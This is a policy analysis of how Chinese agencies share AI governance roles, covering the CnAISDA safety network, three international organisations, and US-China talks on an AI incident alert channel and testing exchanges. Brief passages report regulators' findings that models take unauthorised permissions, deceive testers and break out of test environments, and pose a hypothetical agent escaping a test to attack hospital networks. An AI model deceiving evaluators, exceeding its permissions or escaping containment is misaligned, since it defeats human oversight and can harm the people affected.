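The planning commission appears to support CnAISDA, but nothing public shows that it gives the network orders. CAICT's report on CnAISDA's main meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, republished by the Chinese site Secrss, lists Huo Fupeng among the speakers. Huo directs a centre for innovation-driven development under the commission. A deputy mayor of Shanghai also spoke, so an appearance there is weak evidence of control. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, by the same researchers as the Singer study, reports that a commission official publicly confirmed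 that CnAISDA had government backing.

### What CnAISDA can do

CnAISDA can represent China in meetings with foreign safety institutes, bring Chinese experts together and advise the government. It does not test models itself and has no known power to make companies submit them. In 2025 it had no staff or budget of its own, and its contact address was at Tsinghua. The British institute started with about £50 million a year and had more than 100 full-time staff, according to Singer and colleagues.

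Some of CnAISDA's members, including CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, do test models. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst who wrote part of Graylin and colleagues' report, considers the laboratory perhaps the most capable Chinese institution for this work. But he sees little public evidence that it can legally demand access to a company's unreleased model. The laboratory also develops its own models, so it would be evaluating its competitors' models.

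When it was founded, CnAISDA proposed more than it has the power to carry out. Its members want governance talks to take place mainly at the UN, while safety institutes exchange methods and discuss shared risks. They also call for scientists and governments to agree on red lines and for countries to be able to stop dangerous models from spreading. In English, they call for "early warning thresholds" for AI that could threaten human existence, but in Chinese they call only for early warnings. CnAISDA's name also puts safety before development in English and after it in Chinese. Singer and colleagues think this may be a way to appeal to both foreign and domestic audiences.

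The July 2025 meeting in Shanghai brought together four Turing Award winners, including Yao, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and more than 20 other experts. CAICT and other members also released an expanded version of the safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies had signed in December 2024. Companies that sign the new version agree to assess how people might misuse advanced AI in high-risk settings and to share their experience with foreign counterparts. DeepSeek, which had signed the first version, was missing from the second round, according to AI Frontiers. The commitments are voluntary, so CnAISDA could not require DeepSeek to take part.

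A year later CnAISDA organised a closed meeting on testing advanced AI and protecting critical infrastructure. Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) reports that more than 70 people took part, including conference delegates from Britain, the United States, Singapore and India. Yao presented his team's work on automated testing and warned of misuse, loss of control over AI that works for long periods, and the erosion of people's ability to think. Participants discussed how countries might recognise one another's safety standards. Tsinghua reported no agreement or joint test. CnAISDA has therefore served as a point of contact for foreign experts, which is what its form allows.

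Analysts disagree about whether China chose this arrangement deliberately. Triolo argues that it did, because China also governs semiconductors and quantum technology through overlapping institutions. He sees the members specialising, with Shanghai building testing tools and Beijing institutes working out which risks to test for and what the standards should be. Geopolitechs, whose author attended events at the Paris summit, describes a loose network without a secretariat and interprets this as a sign that the institutes lacked a common leader and that the government might not have decided what it wanted.

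The rival bids and the months of delay fit Geopolitechs' reading better, at least for 2024. The division of labour that Triolo observed in 2026 could have developed later, as each institute concentrated on what it already did well. The leadership may also have accepted the network as a stopgap and later found it suited them.

### Three international organisations

The World Internet Conference, the World Data Organization and the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) have different Chinese backers. Each can give its backers foreign contacts, a permanent staff and a place to promote their ideas on rules and standards. An agency without such an organization would have to present its proposals at someone else's event.

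| | World Internet Conference | World Data Organization | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese backer | CAC | Most likely the National Data Administration, under the planning commission | Central leadership and Foreign Ministry, with Shanghai as host |
| Legal form | International organisation since 2022 | Non-governmental organisation, founded March 2026 | Intergovernmental organisation, treaty signed July 2026 |
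| Seat | Beijing, with an annual summit in Wuzhen | Beijing | Shanghai |
| Founders or members | Founders include technology companies and an industry association | More than 200 members, mostly businesses | 37 states had signed by the end of July 2026 |
| Work related to AI | Expert discussions on standards, reports on the safety of advanced AI | Advice and standards on data | Training, access to AI, coordination of rules and standards |

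Their work overlaps enough to make rivalry plausible. All three deal with standards, and the mandates of both the World Internet Conference and WAICO could cover the risks of advanced AI. The agencies behind them also publish separate proposals. Around the World AI Conference in July 2026, the planning commission released its plan for AI cooperation and the CAC issued an initiative on governing AI agents, according to DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments. The industry ministry guided a third document, on AI ethics. The planning commission's plan also addresses ethics, proposing international cooperation on governing research, according to a summary from Fudan University. A foreign official who wanted to discuss AI ethics with China could reasonably have approached either the ministry or the commission.

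However, there is no public sign that the backers of the three organisations have opposed one another. The CAC's standards committee recommends WAICO as a platform for international cooperation. SESEC reports that WAICO's priorities include advancing AI+, the programme that the planning commission leads at home. So the commission has a stake in an organisation whose treaty the foreign minister signed. The proposals of July 2026 also shared a message. Johanna Costigan, a contributor to DigiChina's collection, points out that the CAC called for respect for different models of governance and that Xi's speech defended the diversity of civilisations.

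WAICO and the World Data Organization could sensibly divide the work, because governments join WAICO and most of the World Data Organization's members are companies. Companies don't need a treaty to get advice on data rules, while a government that wants training for its officials may prefer to deal with other governments.

A single plan for all three organisations is unlikely, because they arose at different times. The World Internet Conference became an international organisation in July 2022, before ChatGPT existed and more than a year before the National Data Administration opened. Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO only in 2025. More likely, each agency took its domestic work abroad when it had the chance, and the leadership approved each organisation separately. Officials could then have coordinated the two newer ones, which opened within four months of each other.

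No dispute has become public, and the leadership has supported both of the newer organisations without ranking them. Xi sent a message to the founding meeting of the World Data Organization and promoted WAICO himself. The choice of WAICO's staff will be better evidence of the leadership's priorities. WAICO had not yet settled who would lead it when SESEC described the organisation after the signing. A secretariat full of diplomats would favour the Foreign Ministry, while one drawn from the planning commission would suggest that economic cooperation comes first.

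Agencies may also have less to compete for than these organisations' names suggest. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, another contributor to DigiChina's collection, notes that China's earlier attempts to create technology governance organisations have not been particularly successful. She thinks WAICO's offer is more attractive than most but wants to see a broader range of countries join.

### How disputes end

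In all three cases, the government gave several institutions a role instead of choosing one. For the generative AI rules, it did this by having several agencies sign a joint text. This works when one agency already leads and the others want changes to particular clauses. The joint text binds companies, and each agency that signed it has publicly accepted it.

An umbrella body such as CnAISDA is easier to agree on because its members give up nothing. It also leaves undecided who could both test advanced models and demand access to them. Asia Society's analysts think agencies check one another's authority throughout Chinese AI policy. If they are right, a strong safety institute would have threatened that balance, whichever agency controlled it.

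Leaders can settle an ownership question in advance by deciding it themselves, as Li and Xi did with WAICO. Once the premier had proposed the organisation and the government had named Shanghai as a possible seat, another ministry or city would have struggled to offer an alternative. But the leadership's attention is limited, and the reported debate over the safety institute lasted months. Sheehan writes that the bureaucracy eventually opted for an association but does not say who made the choice.

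Sometimes a more powerful agency can take over a case. Asia Society's analysts write that the commerce ministry may start handling a sensitive technology case before the planning commission steps in. Nobody has reported such a takeover in the three cases here, although the planning commission appears in all of them. It was the second signatory of the 2023 rules, probably supported CnAISDA, and is the parent of the agency that most likely sponsored the World Data Organization.

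The institute is also the best fit for Lieberthal's idea that agencies bargain hardest over tangible resources. People told Sheehan about competition over who would own it, and no public account describes a similar dispute over the principles its members announced in Paris. But a dispute over wording would leave less public evidence than rival institutes with their own websites, so the difference may partly reflect what outsiders can see.

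## Who speaks for China in AI talks with the United States?

Vice Premier He Lifeng, China's chief trade negotiator, led the Chinese side when the two governments discussed AI in New York in September 2026. A Foreign Ministry department had led the Chinese side at the previous round, in Geneva in May 2024. He Lifeng ranks much higher than the diplomats who went to Geneva, but he does not control the regulator or most of the institutes that test Chinese models. As of early December, neither government seems to have said which Chinese officials would run the new dialogue or staff the planned channel for AI emergencies.

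| Meeting | Chinese participants named in public | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Foreign Ministry (lead), science ministry, planning commission, CAC, industry ministry, Central Foreign Affairs Commission | No concrete agreement |
| Beijing summit, May 2026 | Xi Jinping; a finance vice minister reportedly helped to prepare | Agreement to start a government dialogue |
| New York trade talks, 20 September 2026 | He Lifeng (lead), trade negotiator Li Chenggang | Discussion of an alert channel; agreement to meet again |
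| Washington summit, 24 September 2026 | Xi, Cai Qi, Wang Yi, He Lifeng | Dialogue and alert channel |
| Shenzhen summit, 19 November 2026 | Xi, Cai Qi, Wang Yi, He Lifeng, Huang Kunming | Statements on keeping AI under human control |

### The Geneva talks

In Geneva, diplomats and security officials ran the talks on both sides. The State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology led the American delegation with a senior director of the National Security Council, which coordinates policy for the president. The Foreign Ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs led the Chinese delegation. Sheehan lists six Chinese bodies at the talks and three American ones, which were the State Department, the National Security Council and the Commerce Department.

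The Foreign Ministry could have chosen its Department of Arms Control for the talks, since that department coordinates its AI work. Choosing the regional department instead suggests that the ministry saw the talks mainly as part of managing relations with Washington. Sheehan thinks the arms control department would be a better choice if the ministry leads again.

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026, Asia Society's analysts called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. It required nothing of the agencies that regulate or promote AI in China, which may be one reason the leaders could agree on it.

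The Geneva channel ended after the American presidency changed hands in January 2025. Asia Society's analysts blame this mainly on its staffing. They say generalist diplomats and security officials ran it without institutions that both understood advanced models and had authority over them. But a new administration might have dropped its predecessor's channel regardless of who staffed it.

### From diplomats to trade negotiators

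Donald Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026. According to Sheehan, Liao Min, a Chinese vice minister of finance, had reportedly discussed it beforehand with the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. China announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but Washington had not published a matching statement when Asia Society's briefing was written.

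Officials next discussed AI at the eighth round of trade talks, on 20 September. He Lifeng's team met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, for about eight hours at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters. eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026), an AFP news report, quotes Bessent as saying that the United States had proposed a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. The Chinese delegation did not speak to reporters. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in only one sentence, at the end.

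The two governments announced the dialogue and the alert channel after Xi's visit to Washington later that week. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both official texts, which are nearly identical. The White House calls the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and promises the next exchange "by" November, where the Chinese text has "in" November. Neither text names a responsible agency. The reference to a "next" exchange suggests both governments counted the New York session as the first.

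It is unclear whether the November exchange took place as a separate meeting. On 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen summit, Gilad Abiri's opinion article in the Chinese outlet Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described it as due that month. There seems to be no later public report of a meeting between experts. The governments may have counted the discussions in Shenzhen as the exchange, since Bessent had said beforehand that the summit would advance the dialogue.

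The two sides described the Shenzhen summit differently. Xinhua's summary, which the CAC republished, reports Xi as saying that the countries should coordinate more closely against AI risks and keep the technology under human control. The next day, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must be involved in any major military operation, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese summary does not mention military decisions, and Xinhua names no military officer among the participants. The Chinese side may have preferred general wording because the armed forces would have to carry out a promise about military operations.

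### Three Chinese accounts of the dialogue

When Chinese officials explained the dialogue to the public in September, they described it as part of different processes. The first to speak was He Yadong, spokesperson for the commerce ministry, which manages foreign trade and export controls. He announced on 24 September that the countries had held their first dialogue on AI within the economic and trade consultations. He also said that China would stay in close contact on follow-up work through the same consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). By "first" he presumably meant the first in the trade talks, because the Geneva round took place two years earlier. Most of his statement was about tariffs, the new councils on trade and investment, and an extension of the trade truce.

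Foreign Minister Wang Yi stressed the authority of the leaders and the role of diplomats. In his briefing at the end of the visit, which Sputnik published as *中国外长王毅高度评价习近平主席访美* (2026), he said the two presidents had agreed to make good use of political and diplomatic channels for coordination. He listed fields for contact between the governments, including trade, finance, law enforcement and cultural exchange but not AI, and called for regular talks between the armed forces.

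Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun presented the dialogue as part of China's contribution to global AI governance. On 28 September he said China would keep talking to the United States through "inter-governmental dialogue on AI and other channels". He did not mention the trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S.* (2026).

The commerce and foreign ministries may each have wanted control of the dialogue. If it stays within the trade consultations, commerce officials will probably prepare the meetings and handle the follow-up. If it is coordinated through diplomatic channels, the Foreign Ministry will influence the agenda and can keep the talks consistent with China's positions at the UN.

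A simpler explanation is that each official described his own ministry's part. Trade officials had held the talks in New York, so their spokesperson reported on them. Wang summarised a whole state visit, and Guo answered a question about global governance. Their statements did not contradict one another, and the official text allows both arrangements. The differences show what each ministry wanted to emphasise, but they are weak evidence of a dispute.

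### Did the American choice determine China's?

In both rounds, China chose a lead whose job resembled the American lead's. American diplomats and security officials met Foreign Ministry officials in Geneva, and Treasury Secretary Bessent met He Lifeng in New York. Sheehan had described He as Bessent's most logical counterpart because the two already negotiated on economic issues.

Liao Min's part in preparing the dialogue is the best evidence that China was matching the American side. Sheehan points out that the finance ministry has little direct involvement in AI policy, so expertise is unlikely to explain why one of its vice ministers took part. But the ministry is the Treasury's usual counterpart, and Sheehan thought it might keep a coordinating role for this reason. The AFP and Xinhua reports on New York do not mention Liao, though neither lists the full delegation.

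The American choice also resulted partly from the trade talks. According to Asia Society's analysts, Trump had given Bessent authority over the negotiations from which the AI dialogue emerged. The Treasury is not normally a major agency on AI, and the analysts expect Bessent's small staff to struggle to coordinate the other agencies. He Lifeng was already Bessent's counterpart in the trade talks when AI was added to them.

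China may also have had reasons to accept this arrangement. The trade talks take place regularly, and He Lifeng can speak with more authority than a department head. The talks also cover disputes that matter to Chinese AI companies, including American restrictions on advanced chips. According to Xinhua's summary of the Washington talks, Xi told Trump that the two countries should use their strengths instead of guarding against each other. That sounds like a mild complaint about the restrictions, though no public account shows that Chinese negotiators offered safety cooperation in exchange for chips.

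Using the same negotiators for trade and AI carries some risk for the AI talks. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips in data centres abroad. Bessent said that competition would not affect the understanding on military decisions, but a serious quarrel over chips could interrupt both the trade talks and the AI dialogue. Progress on tariffs could instead give both sides a reason to keep meeting.

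The American choice can explain why He Lifeng led, but not who advised him. In Geneva, China brought twice as many agencies as the United States, so it was evidently willing to include some without an American equivalent. It is unclear from the published accounts of the New York talks whether the CAC, the planning commission or any technical institute took part.

### Who will answer the alert channel?

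The alert channel is the most practical result of the talks so far, but public documents contain very little about how it will work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing about who would staff it, what counts as a reportable incident or what either government should do after an alert. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. It is unclear whether the two channels will share staff.

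The staffing would matter, for example, if a Chinese company's AI agent escaped from a test and began to break into American hospital networks. The company might notice first and tell the CAC, the police or the cyber emergency centre CNCERT. Someone would have to decide quickly whether to warn Washington, how much to reveal and whether the company should shut the system down.

A duty officer at CNCERT could probably understand the technical report but might lack permission to send it to a foreign government. A diplomat could deliver the report but would need someone else to check it. Trade negotiators could reach Bessent's staff, but they do not normally handle computer emergencies. The channel would work best if the leadership decided in advance who may send an alert without asking every agency involved.

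EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries have no shared criteria for reporting an incident and no common understanding of how to respond. Without these, one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack. In the imaginary case, American officials might suspect that the Chinese state had ordered the intrusion, and a late or vague warning could strengthen that suspicion.

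### The expertise-authority gap

Asia Society's analysts see an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments: the people who know how to test advanced AI models often lack the power to regulate them or make promises about them, while the agencies with that power often lack the skills to judge a model. A useful negotiating team would need technical testers, security officials, people who understand the effects on industry, diplomats, and access to the top leaders. Neither government has an institution that combines all of these.

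In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has the most experience testing advanced models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate their systems. But the agreements are voluntary, and CAISI cannot stop a company from releasing a model. The National Security Agency has more influence within the government, but its work centres on intelligence and cyber operations.

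In China, the CAC has the authority, while institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory have much of the expertise. The analysts add that these institutes do not appear to have CAISI's working relationships with cybersecurity and biosecurity specialists, or links with the police ministry that would let them test models under secret conditions. If CnAISDA were CAISI's counterpart, CAISI, a government agency, would be dealing with an association that has no official powers.

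Promises about AI are often harder to check than promises about trade. American officials can count the shipments if China promises to buy more soybeans, but if China says a model has passed a test of whether it will help users make biological weapons, American experts would want to know how hard the testers tried to get that help from it. He Lifeng cannot answer that himself, and the scientists who can may not be allowed to share the results.

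The analysts partly acknowledge the limits of this argument. They say mistrust and strategic competition remain fundamental, and that weak institutions help explain why agreements between leaders lead to so little. These causes are hard to separate. A government that wanted an agreement badly enough could put testers, regulators and security officials on one team and authorize its head to settle disputes. Failure to do so may reflect lack of interest as much as lack of capacity.

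### Which agency for which subject?

Sheehan approaches the problem by matching possible subjects of the dialogue with the Chinese bodies best suited to discuss them.

| Subject | Suggested counterpart | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the talks opposite Bessent | He Lifeng, with the planning commission as a logical lead agency | Experience with Bessent and ties to several senior leaders |
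| AI policy in general | Planning commission | Coordination across ministries |
| Compulsory testing and safety standards | CAC and the bodies under it | A national system for registering and testing models |
| The future course of AI science | Science ministry | A direct role in advising the leadership |
| Practical uses and industry standards | Industry ministry | Institutes that test and certify products |
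| Governance at the UN and elsewhere | Foreign Ministry and the party's foreign affairs commission | Responsibility for AI diplomacy |

These suggestions imply a large delegation with working groups, because no agency suits every subject. Sheehan finds that the Chinese officials best placed to talk to Americans often have little power, and that powerful officials often have little experience of such talks or interest in them. This problem resembles the expertise-authority gap. Sheehan would welcome more participation by party commissions because they have more political power than the ministries.

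Sheehan also warns that the United States cannot simply choose its counterparts, because both governments negotiate over who attends, though he has never arranged official talks himself. His expectation about He Lifeng proved right in New York. Sheehan thought either the planning commission or the Foreign Ministry might lead the delegation under He Lifeng, but the public record does not yet show who did. The commerce ministry, which is not in Sheehan's table of subjects, announced the talks.

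### What it would take to exchange testing methods

The United States wants, for example, to exchange good practice with China for testing advanced models before release. In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected such exchanges, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner. Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reports Xie's remarks on cooperation in trade, science and culture, and attributes the details about testing to Bessent.

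Abiri supports discussing what developers must do before release. He argues that this is the logical next step after an alert channel, which helps only once something has gone wrong. The list of Chinese agencies that would have to agree depends on what the two governments mean by an exchange.

The easiest talks would cover methods that are already public, because no Chinese body would have to reveal a secret or change a rule. The CAC's standards committee has published its AI Safety Governance Framework in English, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory has published its method for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. He Lifeng's team could put the subject on the agenda and ask the CAC to send experts from the committee and the laboratory. The industry ministry would probably want its own institute, CAICT, to take part because CAICT also runs safety tests. The Foreign Ministry could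 check that the talks fit China's position on the UN.

Exchanging actual test questions and results would be harder. The state security ministry would probably have to approve any exchange involving hacking tests because, according to Sheehan, it helps evaluate AI's cyber risks. The police ministry and the armed forces might also object. A good hacking test reveals something about the weaknesses its designers know how to exploit. The United States has the same problem, and a June 2026 executive order provides for secret tests of models' hacking abilities.

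Chinese security officials also have reason to suspect that Washington would use the talks to gather intelligence. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials value the talks partly because they could reveal China's advances and vulnerabilities. Americans have a similar worry about China. Some Chinese researchers argue that nobody can assess a model properly without access to it, and officials in Washington may interpret this as a request for American technology.

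EconoTimes cites Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who suggests starting with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. Asia Society's analysts think biological, chemical and nuclear weapons may be a more promising first subject than hacking, because neither country wants others to be able to make them. The CAC's Framework already lists these dangers. Testers would still have to avoid exchanging questions that teach people how to make a weapon.

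In the most demanding version, the two governments would promise that companies in their countries will run certain tests before releasing a model. In China, the CAC would probably write the requirement, and its standards committee would define the tests. The planning commission and the industry and science ministries would expect to comment because they co-signed the 2023 rules on generative AI. They might ask for exemptions or more time if the tests would delay Chinese companies. Someone would also have to make companies give testers access to unreleased models, and neither CnAISDA nor the Shanghai laboratory is known to have the power to do so.

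He Lifeng could not settle all of this himself. As a vice premier he can put pressure on the economic ministries, and he once headed the planning commission. But the CAC answers to Cai Qi, who ranks above him in the party, and the armed forces answer to Xi. A promise about compulsory tests would therefore need support from Cai, and probably from Xi if the security agencies objected. American negotiators would face a similar limit, because CAISI cannot require companies to submit to its tests.

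Sheehan expects neither country to adopt rules because the other has promised to. He thinks the talks can still be useful if each side learns how the other tests its models and then makes its own rules. That kind of exchange needs competent experts more than powerful negotiators. Asia Society's analysts plan to watch whether China includes Zeng Yi, who heads Beijing's AI safety institute, in the talks. Including specialists from the CAC's standards committee or the Shanghai laboratory would be an equally useful sign that China wants to discuss how the tests work.

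## Do agency differences explain the conflict between safety language and other goals?

Agency differences explain part of the conflict. They probably affect how much a Chinese document emphasizes danger, which risks get binding rules first, and why some safety proposals produce no results. They do not explain why China pursues both safety and rapid growth in AI, because Xi Jinping himself has paired these aims for years.

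### Three apparent inconsistencies

Two policies contradict each other if officials could not carry out both in the same case. If pursuing one policy further only reduces what the other achieves, the government faces a trade-off, as it does when it sets a speed limit.

Chinese officials warn that people could lose control of AI, but the same government is hurrying to spread it through the economy. In September 2026, the CAC's standards committee, TC260, said that current problems include models taking permissions without authorisation and deceiving their testers. A year earlier, the State Council had set a target of getting smart devices and AI agents to more than 90% of intended users by 2030. In principle, China can pursue both safety and adoption by spreading simple tools while restricting the most powerful models. An app that advises farmers on their crops, for example, is unlikely to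 escape human control.

The two aims compete when they concern the same product. An agent that runs a company's accounts needs permission to act, and TC260 fears that agents will abuse such permissions. If Beijing ordered provinces to install agents by a certain date, and TC260 then required an emergency shutdown function that those agents lacked, local officials could not obey both. The State Council's first adoption target falls in 2027, and TC260 was still drafting its standard on agents in 2026, so such a clash is possible.

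China also asks for shared rules while insisting that countries may make their own. The 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, in the English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls for norms and standards based on broad consensus and for full respect for differences between countries' policies. The 2025 Action Plan seeks a "widely recognized safety governance framework" that respects national sovereignty. Every government that signs a treaty has to reconcile shared rules with its own authority, and usually does so by accepting only limits it has agreed to.

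Testing makes the problem harder. In the Action Plan, China suggested that countries recognise one another's safety assessments. Its regulators might accept a Brazilian test of whether users can trick a model into writing harmful code, but a Brazilian tester would be unlikely to check whether the model upholds Core Socialist Values. China could therefore share technical rules while giving up little sovereignty, but common rules on content would require it to give up its political controls or persuade other countries to adopt them.

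It also matters whom the shared rules would bind. *Shaping AI's Future?*, an academic article on China's role in AI governance, points out that Chinese data rules mainly restrict companies, while European rules restrict the state as well. Cory goes further and argues that China deliberately combines strict data rules for companies with almost unlimited access for the state. If Chinese diplomats want similar rules for AI, sovereignty and shared rules are quite compatible, because the rules would bind developers and exporters but leave governments free.

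The remaining inconsistency concerns the United Nations. On 26 July 2025, China called the UN the "main channel" in its Action Plan, and Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which is not a UN body. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), which summarises a Caixin report, describes WAICO as part of a push to shape technology governance "outside the United Nations system". The treaty makes WAICO independent but commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres evidently did not see WAICO as a rival. Xinhua reported that he told the conference in Shanghai that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI.

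Other governments also combine the UN with smaller groups. In 2024 the United States sponsored a UN resolution on AI and then hosted the first meeting of a network of safety institutes that did not include China. But China did change its approach: in 2023 it supported discussing a new institution within the UN framework, and in 2026 it founded one through a separate treaty. These two positions would contradict each other if WAICO's members started moving issues from the UN to WAICO, but the organisation does not seem to have started work.

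### Four explanations

Qiao-Franco and van Beek give the fullest version of the agency explanation. They write that the science and industry ministries generally favour lighter controls because these ministries promote technology, while the CAC favours stricter ones. A public backlash against some use of AI usually leads to tighter rules, and foreign competition leads to looser ones. In its strongest form, this explanation holds that the officials who write about AI escaping human control and those who set adoption targets are all sincere, but nobody makes them reconcile their documents.

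Sheehan and Singer put more weight on what the party as a whole wants. They think it hopes to use AI to help with falling prices and an ageing population without letting AI disrupt work, weaken control over information or escape human control. Technical standards and model testing look like a way to do this, because experts can revise them quickly and they burden companies less than heavy regulation. In a 2015 speech quoted by Qiao-Franco and van Beek, Xi said that security guarantees development and that development is the purpose of security. On this view, precautions protect the drive to adopt AI, since a serious accident could turn the public against it.

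Officials may also choose their words to suit their listeners. TC260 rarely publishes in English, so Qiao-Franco and van Beek think it wrote the first AI Safety Governance Framework for foreign readers. Scott Singer and his colleagues suspected that CnAISDA, the network of Chinese safety institutions, has different English and Chinese names for a similar reason. Diplomats can do this without lying, by talking to worried scientists about emergency shutdowns and to developing countries about training and cheap computing.

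Basu is more sceptical, and sees China's rhetoric at the UN and its technology exports as "two sides of the same coin". The exports increase China's power, and the rhetoric helps to make its state-centred approach look legitimate. *Shaping AI's Future?*, which predates the 2023 Initiative, makes the related argument that China found it hard to change established institutions such as the International Monetary Fund, so a new field with few rules gave it a better chance to shape its rules.

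That article also finds domestic reasons for regulating AI. It cites an estimate that up to 100 million Chinese workers could have to change jobs by 2030, which might threaten social stability. The strategic explanation is therefore compatible with Chinese leaders being partly sincere. Under that explanation, they voice their concern mainly where doing so wins supporters, improves China's standing or embarrasses the United States.

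These explanations can overlap, and Qiao-Franco and van Beek use elements of all four. But each leads one to expect different evidence.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies pursue different aims | Texts from the same months differ by issuer; positions change with the head of the delegation or after a reorganisation; leaders' texts are more consistent | One agency's texts vary as much as those of different agencies |
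| Leaders want safety and development together | Leaders pair the two aims for many years, and agencies repeat the pairing | Leaders drop one of the aims |
| Officials suit statements to the audience | The same speaker stresses different aims at different meetings | Officials give the same warnings at home and abroad |
| Safety language serves strategic ends | Warnings cost China little and help it against rivals | China accepts costly limits that bring no diplomatic gain |

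### Comparing documents from the same months

TC260 and the cyber emergency centre CNCERT released version 2.0 of the Framework on 15 September 2025. Eight days later, China presented its AI+ International Cooperation Initiative at the UN. The two texts are very different. TC260 lists dangers, while China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs recommends uses for AI and comes closest to addressing safety when it hopes that development and "greater security reinforce each other". The agency explanation predicts this kind of difference between a regulator and a diplomatic service.

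The texts also differ in purpose and audience, not only in issuer. TC260 published a technical list of risks at a domestic cybersecurity event, while the diplomats were making an offer to governments at a meeting on development. A single ministry would probably have written two very different texts for these purposes. The CAC also raised the diplomats' theme in its announcement of version 2.0, translated by Geopolitechs, which refers to sharing technological achievements worldwide and letting all of humanity benefit from AI.

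The Foreign Ministry's own statements varied that month. On 25 September, at the launch of the UN's dialogue on AI governance, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu stressed sovereign equality and every country's right to develop AI, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. At the Security Council the same month, he said that countries must ensure AI is safe and controllable. The same official chose different themes for a meeting about governance and a meeting about security, which fits the explanation that China's message varies by audience better than the explanation that it varies by agency.

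The ministry's Department of Arms Control also lists both the AI+ text and the July 2025 Action Plan, which devotes a full point to safety, among its positions on AI. If each agency had its own consistent position, texts that the same department adopted two months apart should not differ so much.

It would be fairer to compare texts of the same kind for the same audience. Around the World AI Conference in July 2026, the planning commission, the industry ministry and the CAC all made proposals on international AI governance. The commission focused on computing, data and uses of AI, while the industry ministry focused on ethics and the CAC on AI agents. This is better evidence that the issuer affects the emphasis, because the occasion was the same. But the planning commission, whose main job is economic growth, gave safety more space than the Foreign Ministry had in the AI+ text ten months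 earlier. A simple division between growth agencies and safety agencies would not predict this difference.

CAICT, the industry ministry's research academy, does not fit that division either. In the preface to a January report on AI safety, *人工智能安全治理蓝皮书* (CAICT, 2026), it describes the AI+ programme as a "flywheel" in which innovation and use drive each other. It then argues that industry can achieve lasting, high-quality growth only by building a "safety core" into the flywheel. A report on AI safety would naturally praise safety, but CAICT evidently saw no need to choose between safety and growth.

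The CAC's 2023 rules on generative AI are the strongest evidence for the agency explanation. Between versions, the number of issuing agencies grew from one to seven and the duties on companies became much lighter, while the subject and type of document stayed the same. However, the leaders' own turn towards growth could also explain the lighter duties.

### When the delegation or the organisation changed

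China's position does not seem to depend on which agency leads its delegation to a summit. A science vice minister represented China in New Delhi in 2026, but he presented Xi's Initiative and China's UN resolution much as a diplomat would have.

The talks with the United States are harder to interpret. Diplomats led the Chinese side in Geneva in 2024 and got no concrete result, while Vice Premier He Lifeng's trade team discussed an emergency alert channel in 2026. This difference may not reflect a change in China's position, because the United States had proposed the channel, and both the American president and AI had changed since 2024. China's position on human control hardly changed between Xi's 2024 understanding with Joe Biden on nuclear weapons and his 2026 talks with Donald Trump.

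Reorganisations have changed who writes the rules more than the content of the rules. The demand for human control carried over from the science ministry's 2021 norms into the 2023 Initiative, and Xi repeated it in July 2026, after the industry ministry had taken over the lead on AI ethics.

The July 2025 Action Plan left out the demand, and Xi returned to it a year later. No known reorganisation explains this. International attention had moved from safety to innovation by the Paris summit in February 2025, and by September 2026 TC260 was citing reports of models that broke out of test environments. Changes in the technology and in other governments' interests are therefore more likely causes, though only the drafts could show whether this is right.

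A forecast by Qiao-Franco and van Beek helps test their argument. In April 2025, they expected the science and industry ministries to gain prominence over agencies responsible for security, because growth was slowing and China feared falling behind the United States. The industry ministry did gain a larger role, but the science ministry became less involved in regulation, and the CAC later proposed a compulsory standard for AI agents.

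In their account, the government's priorities determine which ministries gain influence. An agency that gains influence because the leaders want growth is helping to carry out a choice already made. It may push the policy further than the leaders intended, but it did not create the conflict between growth and control.

### Xi's own texts

Xi announced the 2023 Initiative himself, and it calls on countries to "put equal emphasis on development and security". If the inconsistencies came from disputes between agencies, a document he announced should contain few of them. The CAC published the text and China's UN mission had it circulated in New York, so a regulator and diplomats were both willing to use a document that contained both aims.

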